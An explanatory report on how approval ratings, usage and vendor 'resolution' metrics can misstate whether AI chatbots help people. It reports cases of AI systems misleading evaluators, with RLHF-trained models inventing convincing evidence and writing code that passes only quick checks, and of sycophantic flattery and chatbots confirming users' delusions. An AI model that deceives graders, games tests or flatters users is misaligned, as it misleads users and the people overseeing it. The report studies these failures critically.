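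These experiments don't show how common such manipulation is. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they call the risky-action setting unrealistic. In the main version of the 2 percent experiment, the gameable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without that hint. The experiment does show what ordinary training will do if some real users rate this way. In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the flattery was general rather than aimed at a few people. But OpenAI found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and memory holds the kind of information a model would need to target individuals.

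### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators and questions with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. For that task, the researchers tried two preference models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. A second model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people tend to make.

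The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. These evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from both before and after training, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
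| Stories, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed on any task. The evaluators spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models' and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that often passed the few tests an evaluator wrote but failed the full set.

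In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiments. The training code cut the stories so short that in roughly 87 percent of cases the model did not have enough information to answer. The preference models were never given the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. Wen told the critics that withholding the story followed earlier research in which human judges also lacked the full text. The critics reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper does not mention withholding the story.

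They fixed these problems for the general preference model and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they restored the flaws but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended partly on the choice of model.

The critique makes it hard to rely on the size of the story results. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained model, but normal training might not have produced such a model. The critique affects the programming results somewhat less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but nobody has rerun the experiment with these flaws fixed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat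 the human evaluation for either task.

The critics also accept that optimizing user feedback has caused such problems in real products, and one of them, Carroll, co-led the study of simulated thumbs data. They distinguish users from paid annotators because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade its answer, but during a chat it can get a lot of information about the user who will rate it.

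### Flattering advice

Researchers have also run randomized trials to see whether chatbots that people rate highly leave them better off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested flattering advice about personal conflicts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied a month of ChatGPT use. The table also includes the British advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues and the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

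| Trial and comparison | People and length | Ratings or use | Welfare outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: flattering or critical AI, invented conflict | 804, one written reply | Quality up 9% | Willingness to repair the conflict down 28% |
| Cheng and colleagues: flattering or critical AI, own conflict | 800, one live chat | Quality up 9% | Willingness to repair the conflict down 10% |
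| Luettgau and colleagues: personal advice or talk about hobbies | 2,302, one 20-minute chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | 75.6% followed advice, against 59.5% | Wellbeing lower at first, no lasting difference |
| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | 2,028, four weeks | Engaging up 7.4 points of 100, likeable up 5.4 | Emotional health 0.00 SD, social health up 0.04 SD (not significant) |
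| Fang and colleagues: engaging voice or text | 981, four weeks | 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 | Loneliness 0.03 lower on a four-point scale, for equal use |

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is in the wrong. The users had blamed the person who posted, but GPT-4o had not. Participants who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologize or make amends. In the second experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Flattery made them about 1 point surer that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering chatbot higher and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

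So a company choosing between these two chatbots by ratings, or by whether people said they would use them again, would have picked the one that made people less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair", so asking them whether it was biased might not have revealed the problem.

In the live chats, however, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Given how harsh the critical version was, a 9 percent gap in quality ratings is quite small. The live chats also concerned ambiguous conflicts that no outsider had judged, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The first experiment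 avoids this problem, but its participants had no relationship at stake.

Flattery of this kind was already common before OpenAI's April update. The flattering replies in the first experiment came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. On average, 11 models from several companies cleared the user in 51 percent of 2,000 cases where Reddit readers had found the user at fault.

People may also not do what they say they intend to do right after a chat. In an experiment on charitable giving, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues had participants discuss a donation with an AI adviser, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. A company could have mistaken those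 ratings for evidence that the AI had influenced the decision or helped with it. The result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, since the advisers were not trying to flatter anyone into a particular choice, but it is a reason to measure whether people apologize, as well as whether they are willing to. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification.

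### Advice and warmth over several weeks

In the British trial, 75 percent of participants who discussed personal problems with an AI reported following its advice, but so did 59.5 percent of the control group, who talked with GPT-4o about hobbies. Discussing personal problems therefore added about 16 points. Even so, 62 percent said they had followed advice on the most serious problems.

The advice chats score higher on compliance rates, though they brought no lasting gain in wellbeing. The hobby chats score higher on how people felt right after the chat, because discussing a personal problem temporarily lowered wellbeing. An immediate rating can count against a conversation that was unpleasant but may still have been useful.

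In one comparison within the trial, participants whose chatbot had personal information about them were more likely to follow its advice than those who received impersonal advice (77.7 versus 73.6 percent), and they later reported higher wellbeing. This benefit may not extend to personalization in general. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered previous conversations, and it made no difference to their emotional or social health.

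The strongest evidence on whether early ratings predict later welfare comes from a trial by Kirk and colleagues. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions of the same chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. British adults then talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, so a developer relying on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage of the relationship-seeking versions almost threefold.

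Any benefit of the warmer chatbots to emotional health was probably very small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, and even its upper end is below the 0.060 SD that Facebook users gained from a longer break from the platform. The trial compared kinds of chatbot with each other, so it does not show whether talking to a chatbot helps.

The ratings depended heavily on the question asked. People rated the relationship-seeking chatbots as more engaging and likeable but not as more helpful. The difference in helpfulness was only 0.2 points and did not grow over the month. A company that asked "Was this helpful?" would have had no reason to prefer the warmer versions, which is consistent with the health results. Ratings are not always misleading, but ratings of enjoyment may measure something quite different from ratings of helpfulness.

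Return visits might be a worse guide than either. After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot were 6 points sadder about losing it and wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more. About 23 percent of all participants grew more attached to their chatbot while liking it less. OpenAI counts returning users as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but these people might well return to a product that did nothing for their health. Kirk and colleagues measured participants' intentions rather than their later use, so this is a prediction.

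### Loneliness and time spent

The earlier study *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) seems to contradict these results, but both can be true if the relief it found does not last. Participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot for seven days, and on most days they felt less lonely than a control group. This daily comparison measured how people felt just after chatting, and Kirk and colleagues found a similar short-term lift in mood. The control group's loneliness also fell over the week, and the researchers analyzed only people who completed all seven days.

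In a longer study of loneliness, Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their answers at the start. The association with dependence was the largest, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

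A company that judged how well it served people by minutes of use would have rated its heaviest users as the best served. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the trial cannot show that extra use made anyone lonelier. Some people might have talked to ChatGPT more because they were having a bad month.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a different result. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT about 40 percent longer than people with text, yet they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But holding time constant leaves out any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people on longer. The advantages of the voice versions also shrank or disappeared among heavy users. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop.

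Four of the trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, so a deployer can run a month-long study that asks people about loneliness and dependence. The team released its results on 25 March 2025, a month before OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update. OpenAI later said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of how it decided whether to release a model.

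## Records from customer service operations

Every support desk logs when customers arrive, what they write and when each conversation closes. These logs cover everyone, including people who never answer surveys, but in text chat they often don't show whether a customer got help or gave up. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, measured how often this happens, using data from LivePerson, which supplies chat software to support desks.

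### Customers who leave without closing the chat

When a caller gives up waiting on the phone, she hangs up and the system records the time. A customer in a chat queue can type her question while she waits, then give up without closing the window. When an agent becomes free, the system assigns him the conversation, and he replies but gets no response. The logs look the same when a customer reads the reply, gets what she needed and writes nothing more. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company counts both kinds of customer as served.

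These uncertain conversations averaged 22 percent of the total at 17 Western companies, ranging from 3 to 70 percent. Customers who visibly closed the chat while waiting made up only 0.1 to 10.1 percent. The body of the paper treats the 3 to 70 percent range as an upper limit on silent abandonment. The abstract overstates the finding by describing all of these customers as having abandoned silently, when some did get help.

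Separating customers who silently left from those who were served requires reading what they wrote. The researchers obtained about 333,000 conversations that an American telecom company held in May 2017 and labeled a random sample of 650 uncertain ones by hand. They judged that 308 of these customers had left and 342 had been served. They then trained a classifier on most of the labeled conversations, using the customer's waiting time, the agent's working time and the frequency of certain words. Customers who had left tended to write more urgently. In testing, the classifier correctly identified 85 percent of the silent abandonments and 76 percent of the served customers. It also correctly classified 91 of another 100 conversations that the researchers had held back.

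Applied to all the uncertain conversations, the classifier marked 51.8 percent as silent abandonments. The table shows the result per 1,000 conversations.

| What happened | Conversations | How the company counted them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and agent exchanged messages | 705 | Served |
| Uncertain, classified as served | 118 | Served |
| Uncertain, classified as silent abandonment | 126 | Served |
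| Customer closed the chat while waiting | 51 | Abandoned |

The company's dashboard therefore showed 5 percent abandonment when the true figure was near 18 percent, though the classifier's errors probably make 18 a little too high. If the classifier mislabels 24 percent of served customers as abandonments and misses 15 percent of real abandonments, its result of 51.8 percent corresponds to a true share of about 46 percent. The hand-labeled sample gives 47 percent. Either share puts total abandonment at 16 or 17 percent, still more than three times what the company recorded.

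The company also underestimated how long people had waited before giving up. The average was 7.3 minutes in its records, but 15.9 minutes with the silent abandonments included. The other 823 conversations were "served" only in the sense that the person exchanged messages with an agent, who may not have solved the problem.

Unusually for a flattering measure, the abandonment rate misses customers who cost the company money. Company policy required agents to write to an unresponsive customer at least twice more, ten minutes apart, and the software closed the conversation only after two hours of silence. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that absent customers took up 15.3 percent of the agents' capacity, worth about $5,457 per agent per year. The company therefore has a reason to find these customers, but it can recover the money without correcting its abandonment rate. For example, the researchers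 suggest moving suspected absentees down the queue, though they acknowledge that some of those people would still be waiting. They also suggest assigning a bot to their conversations and bringing in a human only if the customer responds.

### Phone menus and chatbots

The telecom customers were waiting for human agents, and no bot took part, so 18 percent is not a failure rate for AI. An AI agent answers within seconds, so its customers seldom leave before seeing a reply, though they may leave because the reply didn't help.

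Automated phone menus are a closer comparison. When a caller hangs up partway through, the log does not show whether she had already heard her balance or had lost patience. Carmeli and colleagues (2019), cited by Castellanos and colleagues, estimated that 17 percent of customers abandon the menu. They treated call lengths as a mixture of two groups, callers who finished and callers who gave up, and used the menu's known structure to separate them. The estimate depends on those assumptions, and an old phone menu is much cruder than current AI agents. But it shows that one caller in six can give up on an automated service without the company recording a failure.

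The available figure for chatbots comes from a vendor, Simplr, which Lazzaro quotes as finding that up to 20 percent of "contained" tickets came from customers who dropped off because the bot was unhelpful. At a company with 70 percent containment, a 20 percent share would mean the bot helped at most 56 percent of customers. Simplr published the figure in a blog post arguing against containment rates, and "up to" suggests that it picked the worst case, so the typical share is probably lower.

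### How vendors decide that a case is resolved

Counting a conversation as resolved is uncontroversial when the customer writes "that fixed it", but vendors differ on how to count customers who stop replying. Some count silence as a resolution after a waiting period, and others have a language model read the transcript first. The choice affects revenue because many vendors now charge per resolution.

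Intercom, which has renamed itself Fin after its AI agent, takes the first approach. According to its pricing page, it charges for an assumed resolution even when a frustrated customer leaves. It also charges if an employee joins the chat after the agent has answered, as long as the customer has not asked for more help. Fin now also bills for "procedure handoffs", in which the agent completes the steps that the deployer set up and then transfers the customer to a person. These handoffs do not change the reported resolution rate, so the rate and the invoice no longer cover the same events.

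Salesforce, a large supplier of business software, launched a competing Help Agent in July 2026 at $2 per resolution. Its announcement says there is no charge if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy". Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the detailed rule, as explained by Prasad Raje, the senior vice president responsible for the product. Salesforce bills for a session if it has at least two turns of messages, the last feedback is not explicitly negative, and the customer does not escalate to a human. If the customer gives no feedback and stays silent for two hours in a chat, or ten minutes on the phone, the session counts as resolved. Salesforce can therefore charge the deployer for an unhappy customer who leaves without saying so or asking for a person.

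Martin asked whether someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor would count as a success. Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". That is true of any chat vendor, but it does not explain why the unknown cases should count as resolved. Salesforce's own training material, *Monitor agent metrics and scores*, counts similar sessions as abandoned when they time out, also after two hours by default. A deployer that tracks the Help Agent with those metrics could therefore pay $2 for the resolution of a chat listed as abandoned.

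Salesforce agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), so one company may soon own two of the best-known rules that count a customer's silence as success.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and support software to smaller businesses, waits longer than either. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation is resolved if the AI agent shared content or performed an action, such as a password reset, and the visitor did not trigger a handoff to a human within 72 hours of her last message. Because only the visitor can trigger a handoff, the conversation can still count as resolved if an employee notices that the agent is struggling and takes over. Once HubSpot has set the status, later complaints do not change it.

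Suppose a customer types a question, waits for a human and leaves, and the bot that Castellanos and colleagues propose for absent customers then sends her a help article. If she never replies, Fin's rule or HubSpot's would count her case as resolved, even though she never saw the answer.

### Vendors that have a model check

Zendesk criticizes rules of this kind. In an April 2026 article, its vice president Candace Marshall describes a customer who writes that she was charged twice. She gets the reply "Let me look into that" and steps away until the chat times out. Zendesk says many companies would count this chat as resolved and charge for it. It presents its own agent as the strictest in the industry because rule-based checks and an AI assessment of the whole conversation must both confirm that the agent solved the problem.

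According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a model evaluates the text of chats with the company's advanced agents. But for automatic replies that suggest help articles, Zendesk counts a resolution if the customer clicks the article and nobody adds a message within 72 hours. In an older chat widget, one click on an article preview can be enough. A click shows that the customer hoped the article would help, but not whether it did.

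TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that Zendesk's "own dedicated AI evaluation model" would "independently" verify every resolution. The evaluation may be separate from the agent, but Zendesk owns both and bills customers for the resolutions. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, is moving toward the same arrangement. Its AI agent is free for now, but the company plans to charge for each resolution later. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* explains that for a resolution to count, the agent must give a complete answer, avoid a handoff and satisfy an LLM judge.

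| Vendor | When a silent customer counts as resolved | Price per resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | After 24 hours, if the agent gave an actual answer | $0.99 |
| Salesforce | After 2 hours in chat or 10 minutes by phone, if the last feedback was not negative | $2.00 |
| HubSpot | After 72 hours, if the agent shared content or took an action | $0.50 |
| Zendesk | After 2 to 72 hours, usually if an AI model approves the conversation | $1.50 |
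| Atlassian | If an LLM judge approves the conversation | Free for now |

Zendesk's price comes from a comparison of vendors by CX Foundation (2026). The comparison also shows how hard it is for buyers to keep track of these rules. It describes Salesforce as counting a resolution when the customer says the case was resolved, but omits the silent customers for whom Salesforce also charges.

An automated judge is an improvement over a timer because it can avoid counting a conversation as a success when the customer went silent without getting an answer. But the judge can be wrong, and GAUGE showed that a polite transcript can easily hide a failed task. Ada told OpenAI, whose models it used, that in Ada's own tests its system agreed with a human reading the same conversation 80 to 90 percent of the time. The remaining 10 to 20 percent matters a great deal if most of the errors favor the same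 verdict.

The automated assessment can also change. Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* warns that the company is gradually introducing a new assessment from 10 November 2026, and that a deployer's resolution rate may rise or fall even if its AI agent behaves as before. Ada will also exclude conversations in which the customer did not ask for help, such as spam or a bare greeting, which is sensible but affects the rate. Suppose the agent resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations, and 100 of the other 400 are greetings and spam that used to count as unresolved. Excluding those 100 raises the rate from 60 to 67 percent without improving the answers customers get.

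Ada at least announces the date when its measure changes, and past conversations keep their old classification. A deployer that compares October with December will be comparing two measures, but it can find out why. A deployer that disagrees with a classification can send feedback, which Ada uses to improve the model but not to change that classification.

### Confirmed and implied successes

Reporting confirmed resolutions separately is a simple way to make any of these rates more informative. Copilot Studio does this for the deployer, under the labels "resolved confirmed" and "resolved implied". According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, when an agent uses generative AI to plan its steps, a session that times out counts as an implied success if the agent was not waiting for the user to supply something, such as a booking number. So if the agent's last message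 is a wrong answer and the user leaves, the session counts as an implied success.

Deployers can write code that marks a session as "resolved confirmed". They can also hide categories from the outcome chart, which then recalculates the remaining percentages. In Microsoft's example, 95 abandoned sessions make up 60.5 percent of the chart once the escalated and unengaged sessions are hidden. Hiding the abandoned sessions instead would raise the share of resolved ones. Microsoft explains this openly, and hiding categories is useful for comparing two of them, but a manager who sees only a screenshot might not notice that some are missing.

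Vendors usually advertise resolution rates without separating the cases customers confirmed from those assumed to be resolved. HubSpot says its agent resolves 65 percent of conversations across more than 8,000 customers. Salesforce says its AI has resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Neither announcement gives the share that customers confirmed. Salesforce's claim would be strong if customers had confirmed 60 of those 70 percentage points, but if they had confirmed only 10, it would rest mostly on people who left without saying whether the AI had helped.

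### What payment per resolution changes

A good argument for paying vendors per resolution is that a vendor that charges for each conversation earns as much from a useless answer as from a good one. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* adds that older vendors, who charge for each human agent's software license, lose revenue if their AI reduces the need for staff. Sierra, which builds AI agents for large companies, says its own pay depends on completing tasks for the client.

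In April, HubSpot changed its price from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. At its stated resolution rate of 65 percent, 1,000 conversations now cost a deployer $325 instead of $1,000. Each additional percentage point in the resolution rate now earns HubSpot another $5 per 1,000 conversations, whether the increase comes from a better agent or a more generous count of resolutions.

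Rules that count silence as success weaken the argument for this kind of pricing, because the vendor is paid even for customers who gave up quietly. Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 for each customer who either confirms that the agent helped or goes silent. Of 1,000 customers, 300 confirm, 200 ask for a human and 500 go silent, including 150 who left without help. The bill is $792. If the vendor improves its agent so that 50 of those 150 get what they need, the bill stays at $792. If it instead makes the option to ask for a human harder to find, and 50 of the 200 customers who would have asked leave quietly, the bill rises to $841.50.

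This incentive does not show that any vendor behaves this way. Fin's default settings counteract it by handing over frustrated customers without charge. A vendor that annoyed its clients' customers would also risk losing the contract if the client noticed, but the client might not notice because the rate on its dashboard would have gone up.

The deployer could find false resolutions by reading a sample of the conversations in which the customer left without complaining. It has the transcripts and, unlike the vendor, saves money on every false resolution it catches. Martin asked Salesforce how a deployer could dispute a charge, and Raje offered session counts and full transcripts "to verify the rules were applied correctly". A deployer can use the transcripts to show that a customer complained, but if the customer left quietly with a wrong answer, Salesforce has applied its rule correctly.

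Deployers may also have little desire to check whether cases counted as resolved really were. A support director who promised that AI would resolve 70 percent of cases benefits from a generous definition of "resolved" as much as the vendor does. The deployer pays a small fee for each case wrongly counted as resolved, but it also delays or avoids the cost of having a person answer.

In some contracts, the fee depends on an outcome for the company rather than for its customer. Sierra agrees the criteria with each client, and its examples of valuable outcomes include a resolved support conversation, an upsell and "a saved cancellation". A customer who tries to cancel a subscription but ends up keeping it may have received a better offer or given up, and either can count as a success under the contract. CX Foundation notes that Sierra and its competitor Decagon publish no standard definition,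 so outsiders cannot tell what their clients are paying for.

### Customers who come back

Customers whose problems persist often contact the company again, and the company can count how often this happens. It links each customer's contacts across channels by account, phone number or email address. It then picks a period, such as seven days, and decides which later contacts in that period concern the same problem. Finally, it calculates the share of supposedly resolved cases that were followed by such a contact.

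Suppose a company counts 700 of 1,000 chats as resolved, then finds that 140 of those customers contacted it again about the same problem. At most 560 chats resolved the problem the first time, so the rate falls from 70 to 56 percent. The true rate may be lower still, because some customers give up or, like the hotel guest with the duplicate charge, go elsewhere.

Some customers who return will have a new question that looks like their old one, so the return rate is more useful when compared with another. If 20 percent of customers return after talking to the AI agent and 20 percent return after talking to a human about similar problems, the AI agent is doing no worse on this measure. The period for counting returns also has to suit the problem. Seven days is long enough for a password reset, but a customer may not discover a second charge until her next card statement.

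Companies have had the necessary data for decades. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict the effects of changes at a company, bases its simulated contact center on call records from two banks, one from 1999 and the other from 2001 to 2003. The researchers use these records to estimate separately how likely a caller who hung up while waiting is to call again and how likely an answered call is to lead to another contact. The distinction is useful because a repeat call after an abandoned one suggests a staffing problem, while a repeat call after an answered one suggests that the answer did not solve the caller's problem.

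The vendors' billing rules do only part of this check.

| Vendor | What happens when a customer returns |
|---|---|
| Fin | Cancels the charge if she returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period |
| Salesforce | Looks only at what happened within the conversation |
| HubSpot | Reopens an email thread after 72 hours and may charge for a second resolution |
| Zendesk | Treats visits on another channel, browser or device as separate |

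Zendesk promises in its article that its 72-hour window prevents it from charging twice for the same issue, even if the customer comes back. That may be true when she returns to the same chat, but under the rules in its documentation, a chat on her laptop and another attempt on her phone count as two interactions. For advanced agents in messaging, Zendesk also evaluates the conversation two hours after the first message by default, and deployers who want 72 hours have to extend the period themselves.

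In each case, customers who change channels are the most likely to be left out of the count, and people naturally change channels when a chatbot has failed them. Vendors have a partial excuse, since they may not have access to the deployer's phone records. The deployer has those records and can match them against its vendor's list of resolved chats without asking anyone's permission. Banks and telecom companies could do this fairly easily because their customers usually identify themselves.

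### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone lines. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologized, saying its initial assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business considerations.

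The reversal shows that the bank had misjudged how many people it needed, but not whether the figure of 2,000 was wrong. Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose the bank received 48,000 calls a week in May and 50,000 in July, but would have received 52,000 in July without the bot. The bot then prevented 2,000 calls a week, even though calls rose by 2,000 a week. Deciding between the two accounts would require the weekly records and a reasonable estimate of how many calls the bank would have received without the bot.

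Even if accurate, the bank's number was weak support for the cuts. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day. Full-time employees should have been handling many more than that unless a typical call took most of an hour.

The case also doesn't show how the bot treated callers. If 2,000 fewer calls a week reached the staff, the bot may have answered those calls well, or the callers may have hung up. If some of them then rang again, the bot would have added to the call volume that the union described. The union had a strong interest in disproving the bank's claim, but the union's evidence about overtime is hard to explain away, because a bank with fewer calls to answer should not need extra hours. The employees were not part of the management that produced the number, and they could see the queue.

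### Klarna's assistant

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer service chats. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that customers now finished in less than two minutes instead of eleven.

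In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organizing its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept using the assistant. By late 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at launch, and still reported that customer satisfaction was on par with human service.

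Quality may have fallen without the satisfaction score showing it. Suppose that human agents used to score 90 percent on simple questions and 70 percent on disputes. The company then gives the simple questions to an AI, which scores 72 percent on them, and leaves the disputes to people, who still score 70. The AI's score is now close to the human agents' score, although customers with simple questions are much less satisfied than before. A fair comparison would assign similar questions to the AI and to people at random.

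But Siemiatkowski gave no measurements either. He may have meant the outsourced human agents or the difficulty of reaching one, neither of which a satisfaction survey about AI chats would cover. Klarna was also preparing to go public and had reasons to appear to care about service. An executive's admission contradicting the company's earlier publicity is more credible than the publicity, but it is not a measure of quality.

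The drop in repeat inquiries is the best of Klarna's figures because it depends on what customers did afterward, though repeat inquiries can also fall because customers stop trying. The figure would be more convincing if Klarna had published the period, the channels and the types of question it covered. With those details and a randomized comparison, Klarna could have settled whether its assistant served people as well as its staff did. The information it published doesn't prove either its early claim or its later admission.

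### What consumers report

Consumer surveys reach people who stopped replying during a chat, including those who have since switched companies. Qualtrics reported in October 2025 that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. The survey covered more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, making it broader than any single deployer's records.

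Qualtrics sells software for surveying customers and analyzing their experience, so it gains when companies worry that their AI is serving customers badly. But it has no obvious stake in any particular chatbot, and the respondents had no reason to protect one. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on people's memories of very different services, from old menu-driven bots to current AI agents. Someone could also have answered "no benefit" because their problem remained unsolved, or because they got a refund but would have preferred to deal with a person.

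Some of the difference between customer service and other uses of AI would probably remain even if the AI were equally good at both. People choose to ask a chatbot for a recipe, but they contact customer service because something has gone wrong, often with no other option on the screen.

The survey also does not show that vendors exaggerate. HubSpot and Salesforce themselves count 30 to 35 percent of their agents' conversations as unresolved, which is more than one in five. The survey and vendor figures measure different things, since a person who has had several chats may remember some benefit even if one failed. To test a vendor's rate, a survey would have to sample conversations that the vendor counted as resolved.

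## Companies' studies of their own chatbot conversations

A support desk can check whether a refund went through, but when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner, the company has only the transcript and perhaps a thumbs-up. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI have published studies that used language models to search very large numbers of such transcripts for signs that a conversation was going badly for the user.

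The main advantage of these studies is their size, because some harms are too rare to show up in an experiment. In the British advice trial, 2,302 people had one conversation each, so a problem that arises once in 1,300 conversations would have turned up about twice.

### How Anthropic scored 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched a week of Claude.ai conversations from December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and the two outside authors supervised. By the paper's definition, a conversation disempowers a user to the extent that it leaves her with false beliefs, gives her value judgments that are not really her own, or leads her to act against her values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values or what she did next, so the study mostly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning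 whether a conversation is of a kind that could have these effects.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a moderate case | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI fails to challenge a serious misperception | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user asks to be told whether she is a good person | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
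| Actions | The user often asks what to do about significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were plainly about code or facts, which left 110,233 of 1,499,397. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as a user in crisis. If the potential for distortion was at least moderate, it checked for evidence that the user had adopted a false belief or had acted on the AI's words and regretted it.

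Mild cases were far more common than severe ones. Anthropic found mild cases of each kind in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use. A company-wide average can therefore look reassuring mainly because so many people use Claude to write code.

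Opus found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) and had taken an action they regretted in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then written that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, since users who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

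### What users gave a thumbs-up

The researchers then ran the same classifiers on 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8 percent had a thumbs-up.

| Rated conversations | Share with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above the 79.8% baseline |
| User seems to have adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
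| User seems to have acted on the AI's words and regretted it | Well below the baseline |
| User seems to have made a value judgment that was not her own | Well below the baseline |

A deployer that looked only at user ratings would count the flagged conversations among its better ones. Someone whom Claude has persuaded that her colleagues are spying on her will rate the conversation highly because she thinks it helped her discover the spying. If two versions of a chatbot differed only in how often they produced flagged conversations, the ratings would favor the version that produced more of them. The deployer would hear about the harm only from people who had noticed it, returned to the chat and clicked thumbs-down.

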